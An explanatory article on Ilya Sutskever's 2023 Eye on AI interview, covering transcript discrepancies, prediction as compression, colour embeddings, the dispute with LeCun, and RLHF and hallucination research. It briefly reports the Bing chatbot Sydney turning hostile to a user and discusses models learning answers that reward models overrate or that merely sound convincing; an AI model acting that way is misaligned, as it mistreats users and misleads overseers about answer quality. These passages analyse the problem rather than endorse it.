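# Ilya Sutskever's March 2023 interview on Eye on AI

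## What was the interview, and what was said in it?

In March 2023 the journalist Craig S. Smith interviewed Ilya Sutskever for his podcast Eye on AI. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. They talked for a little over forty minutes, mainly about large language models. These programs, including the one behind ChatGPT, learn from a vast body of text how to produce their own. Sutskever argued that a model has to learn about the world to predict what people write about it. He also thought it quite likely that corrections from people would stop models from inventing facts.

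Smith is a former correspondent and executive at The New York Times. Sutskever led research at OpenAI, and Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023) describes him as "one of the architects behind the GPT models". GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) is OpenAI's series of language models.

### Dates and versions

Eye on A.I. (2023) published the episode on 15 March, one day after OpenAI released GPT-4. Smith wrote in the introduction to an edited transcript on HackerNoon that the conversation took place "shortly before the release of GPT-4", without giving the date. Sutskever presumably knew the new model well by then, but he does not mention it in the recording.

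Sutskever does not discuss the challenges of developing GPT-4, how AI could help with climate change and poverty, or the need for transparent systems, although the show notes say he does and the episode's title refers to GPT-4. The closest he comes is a remark at the very end that AI, if people build it the right way, could be "incredibly helpful in pretty much any situation". The timestamps on the same page are a much better guide to the conversation. Sutskever did talk about GPT-4 at length that week with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* describes that conversation, which was recorded the day after GPT-4's launch.

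Smith's edited transcript is the easiest version to quote, but it is much shorter than the recording. Smith cut an exchange about "The Bitter Lesson", an essay on scaling by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He also cut Sutskever's statement that "prediction is compression" and a question comparing how much data the brain and language models each learn from. The timestamps on the episode page suggest that the exchanges on scaling and data were part of the original conversation, since the entry at 11:42 is about choosing something specific to scale and the one at 35:10 is about learning more skills from less data.

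Smith altered one of Sutskever's examples in the printed version. Sutskever described how Sydney, the persona of the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, became aggressive when a user called Google the better search engine. Smith's text has "ChatGPT", in square brackets, where Sutskever spoke of Sydney. Anyone who reads only the printed version will therefore think the chatbot was OpenAI's own product, and may not understand why it defended Bing.

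Coconote's automatic transcript, *Ilya Sutskever's Insights on AI Evolution*, has the fuller wording, but it too has faults, including garbled sentences and "switzerberger" for Sutskever's surname. In the transcript, Smith introduces Sutskever as one of the minds behind GPT-3, but the printed introduction has GPT-4. Smith may have updated the number for print, or the software may have misheard him, and only the audio can settle which happened.

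### From Toronto to the transformer

Smith began with Sutskever's early life. Born in Russia and raised in Israel, Sutskever moved to Canada as a teenager, and at seventeen he started working with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto. He told Smith that consciousness had "disturbed" him and that AI looked like a good angle on it. The year was 2003, and the field's proudest achievement was still Deep Blue, the IBM program that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue searched through a tree of possible moves and scored the resulting positions by a simple method. It did not learn, so Sutskever could not see how anything like it would ever apply to the real world. (The printed version has "research" for "tree search", which rather spoils the point.)

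A neural network is a web of simple units that loosely resemble brain cells. It learns from examples, as training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network's outputs improve. Sutskever said that in 2003 nobody knew whether such networks were good for anything.

That changed in 2012 with AlexNet, a network that Sutskever built with Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky. They entered it in a competition to identify what was shown in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Hinton had told Smith that Sutskever's excitement led the group to enter, and that Krizhevsky had the coding skills to train the network.

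Sutskever's excitement came from an argument that starts with the fact that people recognise objects quickly, even though the brain is a neural network with slow neurons. He did not explain to Smith why the slowness matters, but it limits how many steps recognition can take. A neuron can fire about a hundred times a second, so if recognition takes a tenth of a second, there is time for only about ten sequential steps. An artificial network with about ten layers, each performing one step, should therefore be deep enough. Since the brain already recognises objects, some neural network can certainly do it. Sutskever concluded that if a smaller, related network is trained on enough examples to determine the task, the best network that training can find will be related to the one in the brain.

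The rest of the argument was practical, and Smith left it out of the printed version. Hinton's laboratory had worked out how to train large, deep networks. ImageNet supplied enough data. Krizhevsky had written very fast code for convolutions, which pass the same small filter over every part of an image. Sutskever thought that with all this in place, "you will succeed necessarily".

"Necessarily" seems too strong. The brain's existence shows that some network can see, but not that training will find such a network, that one much smaller than a brain will do, or that photographs can stand in for whatever evolution built into the visual system. These were bets, and Sutskever was recounting them eleven years later, knowing that they had succeeded. But the argument did give him a reason to try a large network when others saw none.

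People had labeled the images in ImageNet, but most data has no labels. Sutskever said that learning from unlabeled data, or unsupervised learning, was "the Holy Grail of machine learning" at the time. OpenAI's approach from its earliest days was to have a network predict the next item in a sequence, such as a word or a pixel. The right answer is always available because it is whatever comes next. Sutskever hoped that a network that did this well enough would learn everything there was to learn about its data. By 2023 he considered unsupervised learning "fully solved", so much so that "no one even talks about it".

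OpenAI first used recurrent neural networks, which could not do this well enough. They read a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and keep a running summary, which they revise at every token. If the last line of an article depends on a name in the first, that name has to remain in the summary through hundreds of revisions, and it is often lost. This is the difficulty with "long-term dependencies" that Sutskever mentioned to Smith.

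The 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, a network that does not use the running summary. A GPT-style transformer uses a mechanism called self-attention to relate each token directly to the tokens before it, however far back they are, and to give more weight to the ones that matter. Sutskever said that the advantage was clear to him "literally the next day" and that OpenAI switched right away. The results improved, and the team kept making the network bigger, which led to GPT-3. This is his own brief recollection, and it may leave out false starts. Smith asked whether Sutton's essay had influenced him. Sutskever said it had not, and that he thought the essay overstated its case.

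### The awards Smith never won

About fourteen minutes in, Smith raised the shortcomings of language models and described asking ChatGPT about himself. It recognised him as a journalist and named newspapers he had worked for, but then "went on and on about awards that I've never won". He said it all read beautifully, but "none of it connected to the underlying reality". In print he softened this to "little of it", which is more accurate because ChatGPT had his profession right. The invented awards are a typical hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact.

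The way a model learns helps explain how it might come to produce them. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns next-token prediction from a vast body of text. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might follow, and the training procedure adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually does. Suppose many of the texts are profiles of newspaper correspondents, and a good number of these mention a prize. A model that has learned this pattern will give some probability to a prize in the next profile, whoever the correspondent is. A model that has been pretrained but not trained further is called a base model. If a base model has seen little about Smith in particular, it will continue a profile of him the way such profiles usually go, and may well include an award or two.

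After pretraining, OpenAI trained ChatGPT further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and developers adjust the model to produce outputs that those people rate highly. A judge who checked Smith's career would give a low rating to an output that listed the awards. Sutskever similarly said that pretraining is for learning about the world, and that people care about the outputs only in RLHF: "anytime the output is inappropriate, don't do this again".

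Sutskever first doubted that the limitations people saw at the time would last, since two years earlier people had spoken just as confidently about "entirely different" ones. He then disputed Smith's suggestion that language models learn mere statistics, telling the story about Sydney and arguing that to predict a text well, a model must come to understand whatever produced it. Finally, he said he was "quite hopeful" that better RLHF would teach models not to hallucinate.

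Smith then asked whether ChatGPT would be more accurate the next time if it told him that he had won a Pulitzer and he replied that he had not. He later cut this question. Sutskever answered that OpenAI hired people to teach the model, and that the way they specified the desired behaviour was at present "a little bit different" from what Smith described, though simply reacting to the model was the correct way to teach it. The edited transcript keeps his points about hired teachers and reacting to the model but omits the qualification between them, so its readers will take the passage as a description of how OpenAI trained ChatGPT in 2023. In the recording, which is hard to follow at this point, Sutskever seems to be describing where such teaching was heading.

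### World models, teachers and citizens

Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, had been the guest on the previous episode. LeCun holds that language models lack a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change that a system can use to make predictions. Smith asked Sutskever what he thought of LeCun's proposal for providing one. Sutskever had read it and found its differences from current practice "not very significant". He agreed that a system learns more if it has images as well as text, but thought a model could learn even about colour from text alone, only more slowly.

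He also disagreed with LeCun's claim that existing methods work poorly when a prediction has a great many possible outcomes. He pointed out that transformers already predict the next page of a book, and that OpenAI had used them to generate images as a sequence of pixels. In a passage missing from the printed version, he added that some image generators produce all parts of a picture at once instead of one at a time. He thought the distinction did not matter in principle, even if a tenfold gain in efficiency would be "huge in practice".

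Smith then asked whether an "army of human trainers" was an efficient way to teach a model about reality. Sutskever rejected the premise, saying that a model already has the knowledge it needs after pretraining and that the trainers only correct its behavior, using AI tools for most of the work.

When asked, Sutskever would describe his own research only in general terms. He wanted models to be more reliable and controllable, not to hallucinate, and to learn faster from less data. Smith responded to the last point with an observation of Hinton's about brains and data, and also raised the growing consumption of power. Sutskever conceded that costs were rising, and said the question was whether the results would be worth more than they cost. He mentioned that all of OpenAI's hardware came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

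The last part of the conversation was about politics. Sutskever could imagine citizens one day telling AI systems how they would like them to behave. Smith asked whether a system might eventually become large enough to analyse all the variables in a situation, and Sutskever doubted it. He said a system would always have to choose what to study in depth, much as a person can skim a hundred books or read one slowly, and that it was "probably fundamentally impossible to understand everything". But he said even a mid-sized company is already too complex for any one person to understand, and he expected AI to help with that. Smith cut his question from the edited transcript, so Sutskever's answer, which begins "But what does it mean to analyze all the variables?", appears there as a continuation of his answer about democracy.

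### Sutskever after the interview

In November 2023 Sutskever, who also sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in what Hetzner (2024) called a "failed November mutiny". Altman was back within a week. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and the following month founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to build a single product, an AI that is safe and more capable than people. He has run the company since July 2025. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment that would help raise SSI's computing power about tenfold. In late August one of SSI's investors said that the company's first language model was days away, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

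## Does learning to predict text produce an understanding of the world?

Sutskever replied to Smith that learning statistical regularities is "a far bigger deal than meets the eye". He reasoned that predicting text well amounts to compressing it well, and that a model has to capture the process that produced the text to compress it well. People produce the text on the internet, so the model has to capture what they think and feel, the situations they are in and how they deal with one another. A good enough predictor would therefore have "a shocking degree of understanding" of the world.

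### Prediction as compression

Prediction and compression are mathematically linked. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, a suitable code can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.05 takes about 4.3. In the sentence "She had left her umbrella at home, and by noon her coat was soaked", a program that predicts the last word from only "coat was" might give "soaked" a probability of 0.05. A program that has learned the connection between umbrellas and rain might give it 0.5, which reduces the storage needed by about 3.3 bits.

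Arithmetic coding turns the probabilities into a code. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the piece that belongs to the actual first token, divides that piece among the possible second tokens, and so on to the end of the text. Any number inside the final piece identifies the whole text, and a wider piece needs fewer digits. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the text. The code's length in bits is roughly the sum of −log₂ p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) sets out. Developers minimise this sum in pretraining, so *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes current training as having "a maximum-compression objective".

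The sum leaves out the size of the model. A model that had memorised its training texts could compress them to almost nothing without learning anything about the world, so the argument holds only for texts that were not in its training data.

Mathematics supports only part of the step from compression to understanding. Any mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies of each continuation lengthens the average code, so a perfect predictor has to match the output of the process that generates the text. But this doesn't show that anything inside the network resembles that process. For example, people made usable tide tables from past records long before anyone could explain tides by gravity.

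No real model predicts perfectly. Sutskever seems to conjecture that shortcuts run out as predictions improve, until the best remaining way to improve them slightly further is to represent what is really going on. In Coconote's transcript he says that to predict, "you eventually need to understand" the underlying process. HackerNoon prints the sentence without "eventually", which makes it a claim about any model that predicts rather than about what happens as predictions improve.

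He also said that the model learns about the world through "a projection of the world on the space of text". A projection loses information, which is why a ball and a disc can cast the same shadow. If two situations would lead people to write exactly the same things, a model can't learn to tell them apart by predicting text.

His remark that unsupervised learning is "fully solved" rests on the same reasoning, since a network that learned everything about its data would leave nothing to solve. He had a good case for text. Even LeCun (2022), his main opponent here, called large language models "astonishingly successful at capturing knowledge present in text". But the remark was premature for video, a problem many people were still discussing. In *World Models*, the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) counted over 1,300 papers that mention the architecture he proposes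 for such data.

### Colours learned from text

Sutskever used colour to show that text can teach a model about something it has never perceived. A network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar things get similar embeddings. He said the embeddings of colours come out "exactly right", with purple closer to blue than to red, and red closer to orange than to purple. This could happen because training gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts, and writers mention both red and orange when they describe flames, sunsets and autumn leaves.

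Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues had already tested the idea in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They used 330 colour chips that 51 people had named in American English, and kept the 18 most common colour words. For each word, they averaged the chips' coordinates in CIELAB, a system in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. They could then rank all pairs of colour words by similarity, once from CIELAB and once from the embeddings of models trained only on text.

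The best match between the two rankings was 0.33 on Kendall's tau, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. If you pick two pairs of colours at random, the rankings agree about which pair is more alike roughly two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, no significant match remained, so the original match was not due to chance.

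But much simpler methods came close. Two of the three language models scored 0.26 and 0.25 at best, while fastText, an older way of making word embeddings, scored 0.23. Statistics on which words occur within three words of a colour term scored 0.17. The models grouped colours sensibly (violet near purple, lavender and pink) but didn't reliably order the colours within a group correctly.

These models learned by filling in gaps or spotting replaced words, whereas Sutskever was talking about next-token prediction. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) tested six newer models that predict the next token, five of them trained on text alone. It used thousands of colour descriptions written by people, and compared how similar their representations were in each layer of the network with how similar the colours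 are in CIELAB.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the scores were mostly between 0 and 0.2. They peaked in the early layers and fell by about 80% by the last layer, where the model predicts the next token. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", scored higher, with peaks between 0.31 and 0.41. Yet a simple classifier using an early layer of one model, Mistral-7B, could distinguish warm colours from cool ones 96.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

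So these models learn the broad divisions of colour from text, but they represent the finer relations between colours poorly, and "exactly right" overstates their accuracy. Sutskever was presumably thinking of models larger than these, which have between 2 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Abdou and colleagues found that larger models matched CIELAB better, though all of theirs were small by the standards of 2023.

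He had also claimed that images are useful but not necessary, because a model can learn the same things from text "more slowly". Neither study measures speed, but some evidence suggests that images help with the finer distinctions. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) reports a comparison of sixteen networks in which CLIP came closest to people's judgements of how similar colours are. CLIP, which Sutskever mentioned to Smith, is the OpenAI network trained on images with captions. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports that text-only models match human ratings of words best on features unrelated to the senses or movement. It is not known whether enough text would close these gaps.

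### Sydney and the language of psychology

Sutskever's other example was Sydney, the Bing chatbot that became hostile to a user who preferred Google. He thought that "maybe" the language of psychology was becoming appropriate for models, though he granted that one can describe Sydney's behavior as "just predicting what people would do".

The idea has some merit. Calling a chatbot "offended" is useful if it helps predict what the chatbot will do next, such as reply curtly or refuse to drop the subject. A network that keeps this up over a long exchange presumably carries forward an internal state that functions like a mood. But the internet is full of quarrels, and a network might imitate their style line by line without any such unified state. A single exchange cannot show which happened. Researchers would have to find the relevant state inside the network and check that altering it also changes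 the replies in other conversations. Sutskever offered the case as suggestive and did not claim that Sydney felt anything.

### Structure and shortcuts

Researchers have since found traces of the world inside models. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied why the embeddings of the twelve months form a circle and why a simple linear formula can read a city's latitude and longitude from a model's internal numbers. They traced such patterns to regularities in text. How often two months occur together, for instance, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), which extends the theory to musical chords and objects in the night sky, gives the example that January and February occur together about as often as November and December.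 The months form a circle because December is also next to January, and a straight line would put those two at opposite ends.

When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together, the circle largely remained. They proved that this is expected when a hidden variable governs the statistics. With months, that variable is presumably the time of year, which also affects how often people write about snow, harvests and exams. This is a small example of Sutskever's argument that a cause produces patterns throughout a text, even if the text doesn't state it, and that training recovers the cause from those patterns.

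However, the theory also works for simple word-embedding models, so the circle is not evidence of deep understanding. A model can place the months correctly without representing why winters are cold.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such an account in a case where the right answer was known. The researchers simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million sequences to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which in Newton's theory depends on the masses of the planet and its sun and the distance between them.

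The force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a different nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of these laws left out the distance between the planet and its sun. With a comparison model that directly received the masses, velocities and positions, they got Newton's law every time.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest what went wrong. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal ones. But when the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a board with some squares wrong but exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Next-token training rewards a network for learning a distinction only if it changes the next token. A network can therefore stop at a summary that is good enough to predict the next token, so compression need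 not lead to understanding.

How much this tells us about language models is debatable. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a regular orbit. A network could predict the planet's path from the orbit's shape, as Kepler did, without needing to represent force. Text is much more varied. The same cause turns up in novels, repair manuals and physics textbooks, and one shared representation may well be more efficient than a separate shortcut for each. This supports Sutskever's conjecture but does not prove it.

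### The dispute with LeCun

The proposal Smith raised was LeCun's 2022 paper. One of its two criticisms of language models is that their common sense is shallow, because much of human common sense comes from dealing with the physical world and appears in no text.

The other complaint is about uncertainty, since many different things can happen next. A language model handles this by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can make a comparable list of every possible next frame of a video. A system that outputs a single best guess tends to average the possibilities, which produces a blurred picture.

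LeCun proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a representation of the next video clip rather than the picture itself. One network turns the present clip into a representation, and another does the same for the clip that follows. A predictor then predicts the second representation from the first. In LeCun's example, a car approaches a fork in the road. The representations can keep the car's position and speed and leave out the trees along the road, while an extra variable represents whether it goes left or right. Prediction would be trivial if the networks gave every clip the same representation, so the training also has to force the representations to carry information.

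Sutskever replied that transformers already handle many possible outcomes, because they produce a page or an image one piece at a time. For a sequence x made up of the pieces x₁, x₂ and so on:

p(x) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the earlier ones. This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact for any distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 500-token pages has 2,350 digits, but the model never needs to list them because it chooses from 50,000 options 500 times. Once it has written that a car turns left, everything it writes afterward depends on that turn, so it doesn't blur the alternatives together.

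Sutskever thought the paper had failed to acknowledge this. That is unfair for text, since LeCun acknowledges in the paper that the method "works well for text". Images support Sutskever's point better. OpenAI's iGPT generated them pixel by pixel, and DALL-E 1 generated each one as about a thousand "large pixels". Both show that a model predicting pieces in sequence can represent a complicated distribution over images.

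The reply falls short because the formula does not distinguish details worth predicting from those that are not. The car's choice between two equally likely roads carries exactly 1 bit of information. The flicker of the leaves behind it may carry thousands of bits in every frame, none of which matter to a driver waiting at the fork. Compression is a sensible goal for text because writers have already left out most of what is irrelevant. But a camera records everything in view, so a model that learns to compress video may use much of its capacity on details like the leaves.

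Efficiency also matters. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports on V-JEPA 2, a system of LeCun's type. It learned from over a million hours of internet video and 62 hours of robot data, and could then control a robot arm without any data from that robot. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action, against about 4 minutes for a comparable method that generates pixels. Sutskever had called a tenfold gain in efficiency "huge in practice", and this one is about fifteenfold. However, such a system produces no picture of its prediction that a person could inspect.

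LeCun has become more categorical since 2022. He left Meta in late 2025 to run AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion for world models, according to *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026). In the Brown slides, he told researchers interested in human-level AI not to work on language models, and wrote that generative prediction "does not work" for images and video. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a Paris conference in July that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence.

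The claim that this "does not work" is hard to reconcile with iGPT and DALL-E, unless it means that such models don't learn what a robot needs for planning. LeCun's own approach is still at an early stage, and Tech Times reported that preprints by researchers close to him showed current JEPA models to be brittle.

LeCun and Sutskever disagree partly over what counts as a world model. LeCun defines it as a causal model, one that predicts what will happen if somebody intervenes. Sutskever counted any compressed representation of the processes behind the text. A circular representation of the months would meet Sutskever's standard but not LeCun's.

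LeCun also asks in his slides why AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot clear the dinner table. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the Olympiad's six problems, enough for a gold medal.

Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward the model for solutions that pass. This teaches the model what is correct rather than what people tend to write, so its success on such problems may not come from next-token prediction alone. Pretraining must still contribute, because developers can reward only solutions that the model already produces occasionally. Finding out how much it contributes would require testing the base model on the same problems.

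## Can human feedback stop a model from making things up?

Sutskever told Smith there was "quite a high chance" that teaching a model through human feedback would "address hallucinations completely". He had been a little more cautious just before that, when he asked himself whether the model would really learn and answered "let's find out".

Sutskever set no date, but in his first reply to the story about the awards he said he was "not that confident" that the limitations of 2023 would still exist two years later. This is weaker than predicting that they would be gone by March 2025, but it suggests that he expected quick progress. Altman gave a similar timescale in June 2023, when Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist in Delhi who uses AI to invent recipes, told him that a hallucinated recipe "becomes a serious problem" (Fortune, 2023). Altman replied that it would take a year and a half or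 two years to get hallucination to a much better place.

Later in the interview Sutskever broadened the claim, saying that the loop of human teachers "or some other variant" would teach the model and that "something here should work". It is hard to think of evidence that could refute a claim that broad, so the narrower claim about human feedback is more useful to test.

### How RLHF works

Sutskever gave pretraining and RLHF separate roles because, he said, a language model is better at learning about the world than at producing good outputs. He said there were "technical reasons" for this but didn't say what they were.

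RLHF usually begins with imitation. People write good answers to sample prompts, and developers train the base model to predict those answers token by token. Next, the model produces several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. If answers A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

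P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the rankings people gave.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model's behavior becomes very different from its original behavior, because it might otherwise learn to give strange answers that the reward model overrates.

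In this last step, the corrections come from the reward model, a network that has learned what people tend to prefer, and nobody reads most of the answers. If the people who did the ranking could not tell Smith's real career from an invented one, the reward model is unlikely to learn the difference from their rankings.

### When to say "I don't know"

John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, gave some of the missing technical reasons in a 2023 talk that The Decoder summarised. One is that training a model to imitate correct answers can teach it to guess. Suppose a training example gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars*. The model almost certainly learned this in pretraining, so the example teaches it to state information it already has. Another example gives "Solo" as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If pretraining didn't cover that film, the example teaches the model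 to produce a title even when it lacks the information.

The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know what the model knows. Schulman expected the problem to be worse when developers train a small model to imitate ChatGPT's answers, since the small model knows less than ChatGPT. When the writer knows less than the model, the examples can teach the model to withhold things it knows.

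This complicates Sutskever's division of labour between pretraining and human feedback. Whether an answer is good behaviour depends on what the network learned in pretraining, and a teacher who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it reflects that learning or a lucky guess.

Schulman thought models could estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. Imitation can teach a model how to admit ignorance, but not when. Reinforcement learning can teach it when, because it scores the model's own answers. If the model knows the answer, giving it gets a high score. If it doesn't, its guesses mostly get low scores, and admitting ignorance can get a score in between. Training can then link the admission to whatever internal signal distinguishes knowing from not knowing.

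That works only if the scores are right, and Schulman acknowledged that they often might not be. A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, and in the extreme case it has a single error in a hundred lines of code. Raters may lack the information to check a claim, and then they reward "what's convincing, what sounds right". Rankings also show which answer is better, but not by how much. The gap between two scores reflects how consistently people prefer one answer, so an answer with a harmless slip and one with a dangerous error could lose by the same margin.

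### LeCun's compounding errors

Smith took the same question to LeCun for an article in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. *Hallucinations could blunt ChatGPT's success* (C C, 2023), a forum post that reproduces the article's opening, describes Sutskever as "confident that the problem will disappear with time". The article's subtitle gives LeCun's position as "we'll see", but according to Turing Post, he held that repeated human feedback would not be enough.

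In talks that spring LeCun gave a mathematical reason. Let e be the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. If the answer has n tokens, the chance that it is still correct at the end is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is one in a thousand, a 500-token answer has a 61% chance of being correct, and a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1% chance. Better training could reduce e, but a long enough answer would still go wrong.

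The formula unrealistically assumes that every token carries the same independent risk of error and that a model never recovers from a mistake. The word "the" carries almost no risk, while the name of a prize carries a good deal, so the risk depends on how many uncertain facts an answer contains rather than on its length. LeCun has a stronger case on recovery, since one kind of hallucination Schulman described is a model continuing a mistake it made earlier.

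But models now often write out long reasoning before they answer, and they can catch errors as they go. According to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 27,000 tokens per task across the firm's main tests. By LeCun's formula, with an error rate of one in a thousand per token, its chance of getting a task of that length right would be about two in a trillion. It succeeded 59% of the time on one of those tests, which consists of difficult work in a computer terminal.

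Reasoning can help a model recover from some errors. Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. Spelling it out works because the word is in the question. If someone asks which prizes an obscure journalist has won, the question contains nothing the model can check its answer against.

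### Facts without a pattern

The DeepSeek example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different date on each of three attempts, none in the right season.

Their explanation starts with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is true. Mix true statements half and half with random plausible errors, and use a base model as the judge by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model which judges badly must also write errors:

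error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. For each person there are 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability it gives its high-probability statements and their total probability in real text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise simply rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

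A model can learn to judge spelling well because spelling has patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the model can do no better than chance at judging whether a given date is correct. An error rate near one half in judging birthdays means an error rate near 100% in writing them.

How often this comes up depends on how many facts the training text missed, which nobody can count directly. Kalai and colleagues used a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which estimates how much is unseen from what has been seen only once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be of a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A calibrated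 model still gives the unseen birthdays their share of the probability, and nearly all of that probability goes to wrong dates.

This holds even if the training text contains no errors. The trouble comes from matching the distribution of language, which is what Sutskever wanted pretraining to do. It doesn't depend on writing one word at a time, which, as Kalai and colleagues point out, is also how people speak.

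They nevertheless hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their example is a program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic and responds "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. No theorem therefore rules out Sutskever's forecast. The example is weak, though, because the program avoids errors by refusing almost everything anyone would ask. The paper also cites work that found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

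### The reward for guessing

Developers could train a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF also makes models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. These are probably the easiest cases, since the raters know these claims are false and the corrections are usually in the model's training data.

They argue that guessing survives because most tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else, including abstaining, earns zero, guessing earns 0.3 points on average. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the model does better to abstain.

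Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model then gains on average from answering only if its probability of being right is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) They want this scoring in the mainstream tests that developers compete on, since a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

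A model can only follow such a rule if it has a fair idea of how sure it is, and OpenAI's own results showed that RLHF damaged this ability. The GPT-4 technical report, published the day before Smith's episode, compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The average gap between the two was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 after further training, about ten times as large. Poorer calibration doesn't necessarily mean more false answers, and the network may still contain some of the lost information. But RLHF can make a model better behaved while making it worse at judging when it might be wrong.

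Researchers have also tried building the penalty into training. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a hallucination, so guessing was worthwhile only above 50% confidence. Across four tests of knowledge, they reported 28.9% fewer hallucinations than with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also warned that encouraging abstention can make a model so cautious that it gives up correct answers. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, but its reward depends on whether the answer is true, whereas the reward in RLHF depends on what people prefer. Its success would therefore support Sutskever's "some other variant" more than the use of human teachers.

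### The record since 2023

The limitation Smith had complained about appears to have remained in OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, a month after Sutskever's two years were up. OpenAI tested the model on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures much like the one Smith had put to ChatGPT. According to the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1. It also answered more questions correctly, 59% compared with 47%, because it attempted more. OpenAI said it needed more research to explain the increase in hallucinations.

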